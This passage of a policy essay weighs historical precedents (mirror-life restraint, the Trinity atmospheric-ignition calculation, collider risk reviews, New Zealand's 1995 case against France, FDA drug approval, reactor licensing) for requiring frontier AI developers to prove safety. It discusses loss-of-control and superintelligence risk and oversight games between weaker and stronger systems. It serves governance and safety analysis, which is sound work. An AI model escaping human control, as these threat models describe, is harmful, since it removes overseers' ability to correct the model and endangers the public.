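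He instead proposed using the assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts as a checkpoint. Governments would know more by then, and would still have time to write rules before anyone managed the much harder mirror version. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) rejected this kind of gradual rule-making in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They saw few reliable warning signs, and thought the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment became impossible.

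Zhu's checkpoint would be a warning sign if scientists take the route he expects. Adamala and colleagues described another route, in which engineers would make an ordinary bacterium produce mirror molecules, then convert it in stages. Zhu saw too little evidence that this would work. If he is wrong, the checkpoint could come too late. The checkpoint also relies on governments acting quickly, and the American pause on pathogen funding suggests they might not.

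Zhu called it uncontroversial to prohibit the creation of anything that could endanger health or the environment, and he joined more than a dozen other researchers in a voluntary commitment to prevent the creation of dangerous mirror organisms. The practical disagreement is about earlier steps, above all the mirror ribosome, which Zhu expected to speed up drug discovery greatly. At a workshop in September 2025, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Andrew Ellington suggested that the mirror ribosome might be a red line, because it could make possible a self-copying mixture of molecules, which somebody might then enclose in a membrane. The *Science* article had not listed it among the components to block. Banning earlier steps makes a ban safer but also blocks more of the work that people want.

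Other critics objected to the timing. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who supported open discussion but said that banning research or funding now "puts the cart before the horse". It also quotes David Van Valen, the founder of a company that develops mirror-image therapies, who called most of the concerns "overblown". One scientist surveyed in Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody had come close to making such an organism. That is a good reason not to panic, but it doesn't show that the organism would be harmless. It also means that a ban on building one would sacrifice almost nothing today.

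### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Some of the authors formed the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that has supported international meetings. The fund asked the US National Academies to hold the 2025 workshop. The workshop's published record contains individual opinions, not a joint finding. Speakers disagreed about how serious the threat was and asked for a research programme to reduce that disagreement. One thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk.

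In 2026 official bodies came closer to endorsing the warning. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, said that international guardrails should be in place well before anyone can create a mirror organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported the board's March conclusion that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, since laboratories had already made enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The US policy of July 2026 on dangerous pathogen research barred federal money for creating mirror organisms.

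Kalra and colleagues wanted the United States to go further by committing never to develop mirror life, even if it suspected another country of doing so, and to work openly with China on shared restraint. By October, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules and screening of synthetic DNA orders. The American decision binds only those who take federal money, and the UN brief is only advisory, so for now restraint depends mostly on scientists and funders choosing not to try. Ireland reported that no group was known to be working on a mirror organism, though the EU, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

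### Where AI differs

The ban on mirror life took no product off the market and closed no company, because nobody had built the organism and no industry depended on it. Companies that make mirror-image drugs could continue their work. Requiring proof of safety for frontier AI would interrupt the main business of firms that already build and sell such systems.

The expected benefits were also small. Mirror bacteria might manufacture mirror molecules or serve as living medicines, but Adamala and colleagues thought other methods could serve the same purposes. Because waiting meant giving up so little, the warning could succeed with a plausible mechanism and no estimate of the risk. In the break-even formula, if a disaster's harm is 1,000, the highest acceptable probability is about 2% when the forgone benefit is 20, but only 0.01% when the benefit is 0.1. People who want to halt frontier AI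 are asking others to give up far more, so they need to say how likely the disaster is.

The ban on mirror life is also easier to define than a restriction on AI. Regulators can allow mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce, and forbid mirror bacteria, which could, despite the argument over ribosomes. An AI model's abilities, by contrast, increase gradually, and the features that make it dangerous may be the ones customers pay for.

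Specialists largely agreed, too. Ireland quoted John Glass, one of the 38, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Glass overstated the agreement about the size of the risk, but even Zhu wanted to prevent harmful mirror organisms. Experts on AI disagree much more, as Tegmark and Ball did. Agreement on mirror life may also have been easier because so few people stood to lose anything. Van Valen, whose company works with mirror molecules, was among those who thought the fears exaggerated.

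The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research organisation, contrasted mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which countries already had when experts warned of the danger and which gave those countries a strategic advantage. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons in both respects.

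## Nuclear weapons

Tegmark used hydrogen bombs as an example of a technology too dangerous to manage by learning from mistakes. This comparison combines three separate nuclear precedents. In 1945 physicists tested the first atomic bomb after calculating that it would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to declare France's nuclear tests unlawful until France had shown them to be safe. American law forbids private citizens to own nuclear weapons, so no safety case could get them permission.

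### Could the first bomb burn the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. They normally stay apart because both are positively charged, but a bomb could make them move fast enough to collide. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the world.

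A fusion reaction in the atmosphere can spread only if each newly heated layer of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss happens through electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei around them and emit it as radiation. The radiation escapes because air is largely transparent to it.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this energy budget in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the test, but the wartime reasoning was probably similar. Where they lacked measurements, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for instance that nitrogen nuclei react as often as their size allows. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than an exploding fission bomb.

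A bomb would also have to heat a large enough region of air. The particles produced by fusion travel some distance before giving up their energy, so a small hot region would cool before it could sustain the reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that the smallest dangerous region was a sphere 57 metres in radius. Heating it enough would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material. The bomb used in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

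Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. In a 1946 article, republished in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Bethe, 2020), he argued that nuclear reactions around a bomb would be rarer than those inside stars. Even in the sun, he noted, protons would need several million years to use up the carbon.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their report more cautiously than their calculations suggested. They called it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread, but asked for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, ruled it out more firmly. They calculated that the oceans could burn only if they held twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and somebody set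 off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

The Trinity calculation was what Clymer and colleagues, writing about AI, call an inability argument, and physicists could make it before anybody had built a bomb. Ball doubted that anyone could study the safety of superintelligence without building much of it. The calculation shows that this difficulty doesn't apply to every dangerous technology, since theory is sometimes enough.

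### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, gave an interview to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Buck reported that Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were "slightly less" than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* uses Buck's article as the source for a different story, in which Compton decided that the project should proceed only if the chance was below three in a million. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicist H.C. Dudley revived the scare in 1975 with a figure of three parts in a million, and Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible".

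The two figures differ by a factor of nine. One is the result of a calculation, and the other is a limit that the result had to meet. The limit is easier to believe, because the surviving calculations compare energy gains with losses and do not give odds. But both figures depend on what a novelist wrote 14 years after the test.

If Compton did set the limit, he held his own project to something close to a requirement to prove safety. He gave the irreversibility reply to Buck, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". By the break-even formula, a limit of three in a million implies that the end of humanity is about 330,000 times as bad as going without the bomb. That limit is also about three times stricter than the one Wasil and colleagues suggested for widespread loss of control over AI.

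The project's scientists, however, judged the safety of their own work in secret. Daniel Ellsberg, in his book *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that they raised the question with American civilian leaders. Not all of them were certain that the atmosphere was safe from ignition. In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition was "extremely unlikely", a weaker claim than the one he made to Dudley. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for an instant, as the flash filled the sky, that the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe told Horgan that this had never occurred to him.

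In 1946, before an underwater nuclear test, Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what may happen far into new territory, and that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. Bridgman had won a Nobel Prize in another branch of physics and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He worried less about the end of the world than about the public turning against science if the scientists seemed careless and people later learned that the argument for safety had been flimsy.

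### How far to trust a tiny probability

Particle physicists later addressed similar fears. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York commissioned a review of disaster scenarios before starting a new collider, and the European laboratory CERN did the same for the Large Hadron Collider. Reviewers considered whether collisions might create a black hole or a particle that converts ordinary matter into its own kind, or might cause empty space to collapse into a more stable state.

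Physicists' main evidence that colliders are safe was that cosmic rays, often with more energy than any collider can produce, have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years without destroying them. This argument had two gaps. First, a dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray would usually fly out of the Earth, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. The CERN reviewers therefore also looked at dense stars, which would have trapped such particles and have survived. Second, people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival doesn't show that survival is common. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom got around this by using the date of the Earth's formation. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They concluded that a disaster of this kind happens less than about once in a billion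 years.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the collider estimates as their test case in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An expert who calculates a tiny risk, they argued, has calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. It may not be, because the theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or somebody could make an arithmetical mistake. The full risk is

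*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster | sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster | flawed) × *P*(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster from a flawed argument. That is a hundred times the calculated risk, and refining the original calculation would not reduce it.

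In 1954 a flawed calculation led American scientists to expect a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had treated as nearly inert took part in the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. These scientists were some of the best weapons physicists in the world, and they had been right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

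The formula makes strict limits on AI very hard to meet. To meet the limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control, a regulator who thinks a flawed safety case would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe needs the chance of a flaw to be under 1 in 5,000. A complicated argument about a new kind of system is unlikely to be that reliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend seeking independent arguments for the same conclusion, so that a catastrophe would require all of them to fail. Bethe's comparison with stars provided an independent argument that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

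Doubt about an argument weakens a warning much less than a reassurance. If Tegmark's model predicts that a plan for controlling superintelligence will fail 92% of the time, and there is an even chance that the model is worthless, the risk of failure is still at least 46%. Allowing for mistakes can raise a tiny estimate a thousandfold, but it can't lower a large one by nearly as much. This favours putting the burden of proof on the developer, though only if there is some reason to expect disaster when the safety argument fails. Without that condition, the same reasoning would stop any new machine, since no proof is certain. Even if the cosmic-ray argument were wrong, nobody had much reason to think that a collider would destroy the Earth. Ball's demand for a credible mechanism helps to separate cases like this from those where there is reason to expect disaster.

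### New Zealand asks France for proof

In 1973 New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in French Polynesia. France said that it would move its tests underground, and in 1974 the International Court of Justice decided that there was nothing left to rule on. The Court allowed New Zealand to return if the basis of that judgment were affected. In June 1995 France announced a final series of eight underground tests, and in August New Zealand returned to the Court.

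In the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995), New Zealand sought to prohibit France's nuclear tests by asking the court to declare that they would violate its rights. Alternatively, it asked the court to require proof of safety by ruling that France could not lawfully test until it had carried out an environmental assessment showing that the tests would not, directly or indirectly, cause any radioactive contamination of the sea.

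In its written argument, published by the International Court of Justice, New Zealand said France could test only if an assessment found that the risk of contamination was nil. Yet it also said that every independent mission to Mururoa, the main test site, had agreed that radioactive material would leak in the long run. Water moves through the whole structure of a coral atoll, and the undersea explorer Jacques Cousteau thought leakage could begin within 100 to 300 years. On New Zealand's own evidence, France could never have met the condition, so the charge that requiring proof amounts to a ban would have been correct about this rule. New Zealand also wanted the assessment to weigh the benefits of testing against the risks, which would have made little sense if no risk was acceptable.

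France answered that radiation on Mururoa was lower than in New Zealand, and that fears of the atoll breaking apart belonged in Hollywood.

The judges dismissed the case by twelve votes to three, without deciding which side was right or who bore the burden of proof. They held that the 1974 judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere, so underground tests could not affect its basis.

In his dissent, published with the order (International Court of Justice, 1995), Judge Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka wrote that when one country fears irreversible environmental damage from another, the country doing the damage may hold most of the information. France had the details of its test shafts, while New Zealand had three short, restricted visits by outside scientists. Weeramantry thought environmental law had addressed this difficulty with the precautionary principle. He wrote that the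 court could either require New Zealand to show an apparent case of danger or presume the danger unless France proved its tests safe. He called the second approach "sufficiently well established in international law" for the court to use, but he chose the first and found that New Zealand had met that standard.

Elsewhere in the dissent Weeramantry combined the two, writing that if somebody shows that a danger is within "the bounds of reasonable possibility", the burden shifts to those who say the activity is safe. The fears might prove groundless, but that would become clear only after the assessment. The same division could apply to AI, with critics showing that a danger is reasonably possible and developers then having to show that their system is safe. Weeramantry's point about who holds the information also applies, since AI companies, as Akash noted, have better access to the evidence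 than any outsider.

Weeramantry gave one good example of a binding rule of this kind. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic let France and the United Kingdom keep the option of dumping some radioactive waste at sea, but required them to report scientific studies showing that it would not endanger people or marine life. The treaty's members removed the option in 1998.

New Zealand had chosen Sir Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister, to sit as an extra judge. His dissent, also in the International Court of Justice (1995) record, weighs the size of the harm, its probability, the usefulness of the activity and the burden of avoiding the risk. He thought the burden was low, because France needed only to produce a proper assessment, and that the extra tests could not be worth much after so many others. *B* in the break-even formula was therefore small. It is much larger for frontier AI,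 so before making developers wait, Palmer's method would require stronger evidence of danger than New Zealand needed.

France carried out six of the tests and stopped in January 1996. The International Atomic Energy Agency then organised a study of the atolls at France's request. The study reported in 1998 that radiation was too low to cause detectable illness, but that some radioactive material was leaking. France would therefore have failed New Zealand's condition, but might well have met one that required an acceptably low risk. The study took about two years, so requiring France to wait for it would have delayed the tests but not necessarily ended them.

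In 2010, the court went against Weeramantry's bolder approach. Ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, it accepted that precaution might help in interpreting a treaty but said this did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, though they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact content. Even if they are right, governments that want AI developers to prove their systems are safe will have to write that duty into a law or treaty.

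### A weapon that no safety case could license

The US Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to make, acquire or possess an atomic weapon outside the government's own programme. The ban does not depend on evidence of safety, so a private owner could not get an exemption by offering secure storage, a clean record and a promise never to use the weapon.

A legislature has good reason to ban nuclear weapons without asking for a safety case. A safety case is an argument that a harmful event will not happen, but a bomb is built to make that event possible. Better engineering makes it a more reliable weapon, and hardly anyone could want one for a purpose that a legislature would accept. Most uses of an AI model are harmless or valuable, and its developer does not want it to escape control, so evidence about testing, monitoring and design can be relevant to whether to allow it. The nuclear ban is a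 closer match for a narrower kind of AI product, such as a model built to help terrorists make biological weapons. A legislature could reasonably ban that kind of product without asking for a safety case.

So the ban on private nuclear weapons supports a permanent ban on superintelligence, which neither Tegmark nor the *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for. Both would allow superintelligence once people had shown that it was safe. Some proposals for AI laws borrow criminal penalties from nuclear law, but such penalties can enforce either a licensing requirement or a ban.

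Governments also exempted themselves from proving safety. Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and none had to show that its arsenal would not lead to a nuclear war. In October 1949, a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Its members argued that the weapon's destructive power had no natural limit and that the United States could set an example by refusing to build it. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue.

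Truman's decision supports those who doubt that any country will hold back while a rival goes ahead. It also shows a problem with copying nuclear law for AI. If a rule stopped companies but let military laboratories continue, the risk of losing control would remain, because a system that escapes a government's control is no safer than one that escapes a company's. The rule would also create the concentration of power that Ball fears most.

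### What an AI developer could calculate

Of the three precedents, the Trinity calculation best supports requiring proof before a training run. The bomb's builders identified a catastrophic outcome, worked out what would have to be true for it to happen, and showed with pessimistic assumptions that it would not. If Compton's account is accurate, they were also willing to stop.

But the question was unusually easy to define. It concerned one possible event that could happen in only one way, and the physicists could put an upper limit on the danger because the size of nitrogen nuclei limits how often they can react. Nobody knows a similar limit for what an advanced AI system could do, or which quantities a developer would have to compare to get a safety factor. In a paper on supervising superintelligence, Tegmark and three students proposed an equivalent, the "Compton constant", which is the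 probability that a race to build such systems ends in loss of control. Their estimates come from simplified games in which weaker systems try to oversee stronger ones. These games can show that a plan looks dangerous, but a good score would not put a limit on the risk as LA-602's safety factor did.

Narrower questions about AI are closer to the Trinity case. A developer might show that a small model cannot give useful help with a particular kind of weapon by testing the steps an attacker would need and assuming the attacker is skilled. Tegmark's suggestion that legislators list specific harms would produce more questions of this sort, but the list would not cover a danger nobody had thought to include, which was Bridgman's point about new territory.

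The last difference is that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, and making it takes large plants that are difficult to hide. Frontier training also needs scarce equipment that is hard to hide, but copying a finished model does not. Controls like those on bomb material would therefore suit a rule about training better than a rule about release. Nuclear law applies such controls to peaceful uses too, and there, when licensing power reactors, governments regularly ask a builder to demonstrate safety and then let construction begin.

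## Drug approval and reactor licensing

Medicines and nuclear power stations are standard examples of products whose makers must prove their safety before use, and Tegmark used both in his debate with Ball. American rules for them go back decades, long enough to examine their drawbacks as well as the harm they have prevented.

### The burden before 1962

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, left the burden of proof with the government. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes the case of Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had used the extract, but the jury sided with him.

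In 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a chemical relative of antifreeze killed 107 people, Congress required manufacturers to show the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it. But the default still favoured the manufacturer, because approval was automatic if the agency raised no objection within 60 days, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. A drug could therefore be approved if a reviewer fell behind with the paperwork.

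### Thalidomide in the United States

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries were already prescribing, often for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the FDA, reviewed the application. According to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, she refused to approve it despite constant pressure from the company, because she thought the evidence inadequate. The agency's historian, John Swann, told The World (2013) that it "looked more like testimonials rather than scientific evidence". Merrell had not tested whether its rats even absorbed the drug, so their good health was little evidence that it was safe. Kelsey was also worried by reports of nerve damage in patients and by the possible effects in pregnancy (Vargesson 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). Each time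 she declared the application incomplete, the review period started again.

In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with hands or feet attached almost directly to the body. The drug came off the German market that month, and Merrell withdrew its American application four months later.

Tegmark claimed in the debate that thalidomide injured 100,000 American babies, but the official count is 17. According to US Thalidomide Survivors, a patients' group, nine of the 17 had mothers who took samples from American companies, and eight had mothers who said they had obtained the drug abroad. The official count is probably too low. The journalist Jennifer Vanderbes has found about 100 living Americans who believe thalidomide injured them, though many cannot prove that their mothers took it. Germany alone had more than 2,500 cases, according to WETA's *Frances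 Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

The usual worldwide count of about 10,000 injured children is uncertain, and Vargesson doubts that anyone will ever know the true number. Blue, in *Thalidomide, a bitter pill*, estimates that 147,000 pregnancies were affected, of which 24,600 ended in a live birth. The 147,000 figure is the closest published one to Tegmark's, but it covers the whole world and mostly counts miscarriages and stillbirths.

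Critics of the FDA give a different account. Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the agency would probably have approved thalidomide in the end, and that Kelsey delayed it partly because she had mislaid some of Merrell's papers. The story about the papers is doubtful. It comes from one man, who is said to have worked with her at a drug company after she left the FDA, but according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*, she stayed at the agency until she was 90. Hooper and Henderson's stronger point is that the FDA learned of the birth defects from abroad rather than discovering them itself.

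Kelsey's refusal is therefore a good example of option value. She kept the drug off the market for more than a year without knowing what was wrong with it, and the decisive evidence arrived while she waited, because other countries had sold the drug to pregnant women. A government worried about a harm that would spread across borders could not count on learning from its neighbours in this way.

### The gap in the 1938 law

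Most of the harm thalidomide caused Americans came through a gap in the law, because hardly anything controlled drug testing and the 1938 act covered only sales. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors for what it called clinical trials. When FDA inspectors traced the pills in August 1962, they found that nearly 20,000 people had received them, including 624 pregnant women. More than a third of the doctors they interviewed had never followed up with their patients. The head of the FDA told a Senate committee that a doctor could give somebody an experimental drug without asking for consent.

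A release rule for AI would have the same gap if it ignored internal use, and a company could widen the gap by lending an unproven system to selected customers and calling this a test.

Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in October 1962. Drugs now needed the FDA's explicit approval, whereas before they could go on sale if the agency did not object. Companies also had to supply "substantial evidence" from properly controlled studies that a drug worked, and to obtain the consent of the people they tested it on. Regulations issued the following year required companies to show the agency why a drug seemed safe enough before giving it to anyone, and to report serious side effects during the trials.

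### How trials keep the harm small

Today a company first tests a new drug on cells and animals. It then submits its results and its plan for human trials to the FDA and to an ethics board. In phase 1, usually 20 to 100 volunteers take small doses that rise gradually, while doctors watch for toxic effects. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred people with the disease to see whether it seems to work and which dose is best. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. After approval, doctors and companies continue to report side effects, because some are too rare for the trials to detect.

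Drug trials expose more people only after tests on a smaller group have shown that the drug is unlikely to do severe damage, so a failure in phase 1 harms few people. In London in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure within hours of their first dose of an experimental antibody called TGN1412. All six survived, and the company never gave anyone else that dose. Testing in stages works because a drug injures only the person who takes it or that person's unborn child.

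Requiring proof of safety before release would not necessarily have kept thalidomide off the market. Hooper and Henderson quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who thought that even the 1962 rules would have allowed it, because the strain of rodent that could reveal the damage to embryos was not in common use. Mice are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or monkeys. The damage also occurs only if a woman takes thalidomide between about 20 and 36 days after conception, so a trial could enrol hundreds of people without including one who was at risk. Companies now test drugs on several species, and Vargesson writes that there has been no repeat of the disaster.

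From 1977 to 1993, FDA guidelines excluded women who might become pregnant from early drug trials. This caution protected fetuses during the trials, but it also left researchers knowing less about how new drugs affected women once the drugs were on sale.

### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of what the 1962 law cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), in which he counted the drugs introduced in the United States each year. Some were "new chemical entities", meaning drugs whose single active compound nobody had sold before. Most of the rest were new combinations of old drugs.

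| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 43.5 | 17 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

The number of new chemical entities fell by about 61%, from 41.5 a year before the law to 16.1 after it. To estimate how much of the fall the law had caused, Peltzman modelled how many drugs companies would want to launch, given the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and used it to project the years that followed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. He then compared the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs with the benefits they lost from good ones that never appeared, and concluded that the law hurt consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their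 drug purchases.

Peltzman's model was based on only 15 annual observations, from a period when the number of launches varied widely. Launches peaked at 63 in 1959 and had fallen to 27 shortly before the law passed. The model accounts for that drop, but because launches were already declining, it is harder to be sure what would have happened without the law. Peltzman also compared the United States with Britain, where companies had launched slightly fewer new drugs than in the United States before the law and about twice as many afterwards.

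In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the same two countries more carefully. Over the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. Drugs were evidently becoming harder to discover for reasons other than the American law, although Britain had also tightened its rules after thalidomide. By their figures, the American law still did a great deal of damage, but it can't have caused the whole decline.

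Hooper and Henderson use Peltzman's work to suggest that Americans may have 60% fewer good new drugs than they otherwise would. They add that the cost of developing a new drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion by the early 2010s. A law passed in 1962 probably doesn't explain why costs were still accelerating fifty years later, unless the FDA's demands under it kept growing. They also say they know of no published study showing that today's drugs are safer than those of the thalidomide era.

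The 1962 law mainly added proof that a drug works. Proof of safety had been compulsory since 1938, and under that rule companies were launching more than 40 new chemical entities a year. Peltzman's findings on the cost of the 1962 law are therefore mainly about a different requirement from the proof of safety proposed for AI. The two are hard to separate completely, though, because the 1962 law also tightened the control of trials and removed the deadline for the regulator to object. Before then, as Merrell's application shows, a company could submit very weak evidence and hope that nobody objected in time.

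### Faster approval

Later changes to the FDA's speed give better evidence about delay, because they changed the timing but kept the basic requirement. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They calculated that the loss would be at most 56,000 years, even attributing every later safety withdrawal to the faster reviews.

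Also in 2008, however, Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with two colleagues that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. Setting deadlines is a different reform from hiring more reviewers, and it can lead officials to end a review too early.

Americans began receiving Covid-19 vaccines under an emergency authorisation, after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and about 160 million people had at least one dose before the first full approval. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the net benefits of releasing the vaccines faster as unprecedented. The companies still had to supply evidence before anyone sold a dose. Officials mostly saved time by reviewing results as they came in and accepting a shorter follow-up.

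### Is "one in 10,000 years" the law?

In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, Tegmark says the law requires a company to calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor. Ball replies that practice is considerably more complicated. He is right, and the law is also more complicated than Tegmark's description.

The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but sets no numerical limit on risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, applies this standard through detailed engineering rules, for example that a safety system must still work if any one of its components fails. In 1986 the commission issued a policy statement setting safety goals. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of being killed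 in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. To help staff apply the goals, the commissioners endorsed a benchmark in 1990 of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage, in which the fuel overheats badly enough to start melting. A hundred reactors that just met this benchmark would have about one such accident a century.

Tegmark's description is more accurate for new designs. Since 1989, companies seeking approval for a standard design have had to submit a risk assessment, which NRC staff compare with the benchmark. Makers now claim risks far below it. Westinghouse calculates a risk of less than one in a million per reactor-year for its AP1000. But most of the reactors running in America today received construction permits before anyone had calculated such a risk. The first full study, published in 1975, estimated the risk at about one in 20,000 per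 reactor-year.

Reactor builders did not always need a complete safety argument before construction. Under the old two-step process, a company got a construction permit on preliminary evidence and an operating licence when the plant was finished. Trade unions sued over the Fermi reactor near Detroit because the government had let construction begin while its own advisers still had doubts. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the full finding of safety could wait until the plant was ready to run. Five years later a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant at Fermi and part of the fuel melted, although hardly any radiation escaped.

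Under the two-step process, a company could also build a reactor and never run it commercially. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but ran only in low-power tests, because local authorities would not take part in an evacuation plan.

### Calculating the risk of core damage

Engineers cannot measure an accident rate of one in 10,000 years by watching one reactor, so they estimate it. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and use the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to calculate how likely the safety systems are to stop each one.

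In a simplified example, a plant loses its outside electricity once in 30 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and a steam-driven pump that can cool the core until the power returns but fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the fuel melts this way once in 30 × 50 × 50 × 10 years, or 750,000 years. Analysts add up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences.

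The weak point is the assumption that the two generators fail independently. If one generator failure in 20 comes from a fault that disables both machines, the chance of losing both rises from one in 2,500 to about one in 700, and the core melts once in about 210,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all the diesel generators at once. That accident destroyed three cores, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 destroyed one each. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so they have lost about one core every 4,000 reactor-years. That is worse than the benchmark, though the comparison is unfair to modern American designs and includes a Soviet type that no American regulator would have approved.

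Engineers could check parts of the calculation by experiment. In the Idaho desert, government researchers deliberately blew up a small reactor in 1954, and in the 1980s they melted fuel in another built to simulate accidents. Like phase 1 drug trials, these tests let reactor builders study failures where few people could be hurt.

### Licensed reactors that nobody finished

Utilities ordered about 250 reactors in the United States and cancelled nearly half of them. They completed none of those ordered between 1974 and the 2000s. The commission issued a construction permit in 1978 and did not issue another until 2012. Only two reactors that began construction after 1978 have gone into commercial service, Vogtle 3 in 2023 and Vogtle 4 in 2024, both in Georgia. Together they cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

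Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and four in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, apparently because growth in demand for electricity had collapsed after the oil crisis and interest rates were rising. Those who blame regulation instead point out that the NRC rewrote its rules while plants were being built, especially after Three Mile Island, so builders had to tear out finished work. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that this "ratcheting" had quadrupled the cost of a plant.

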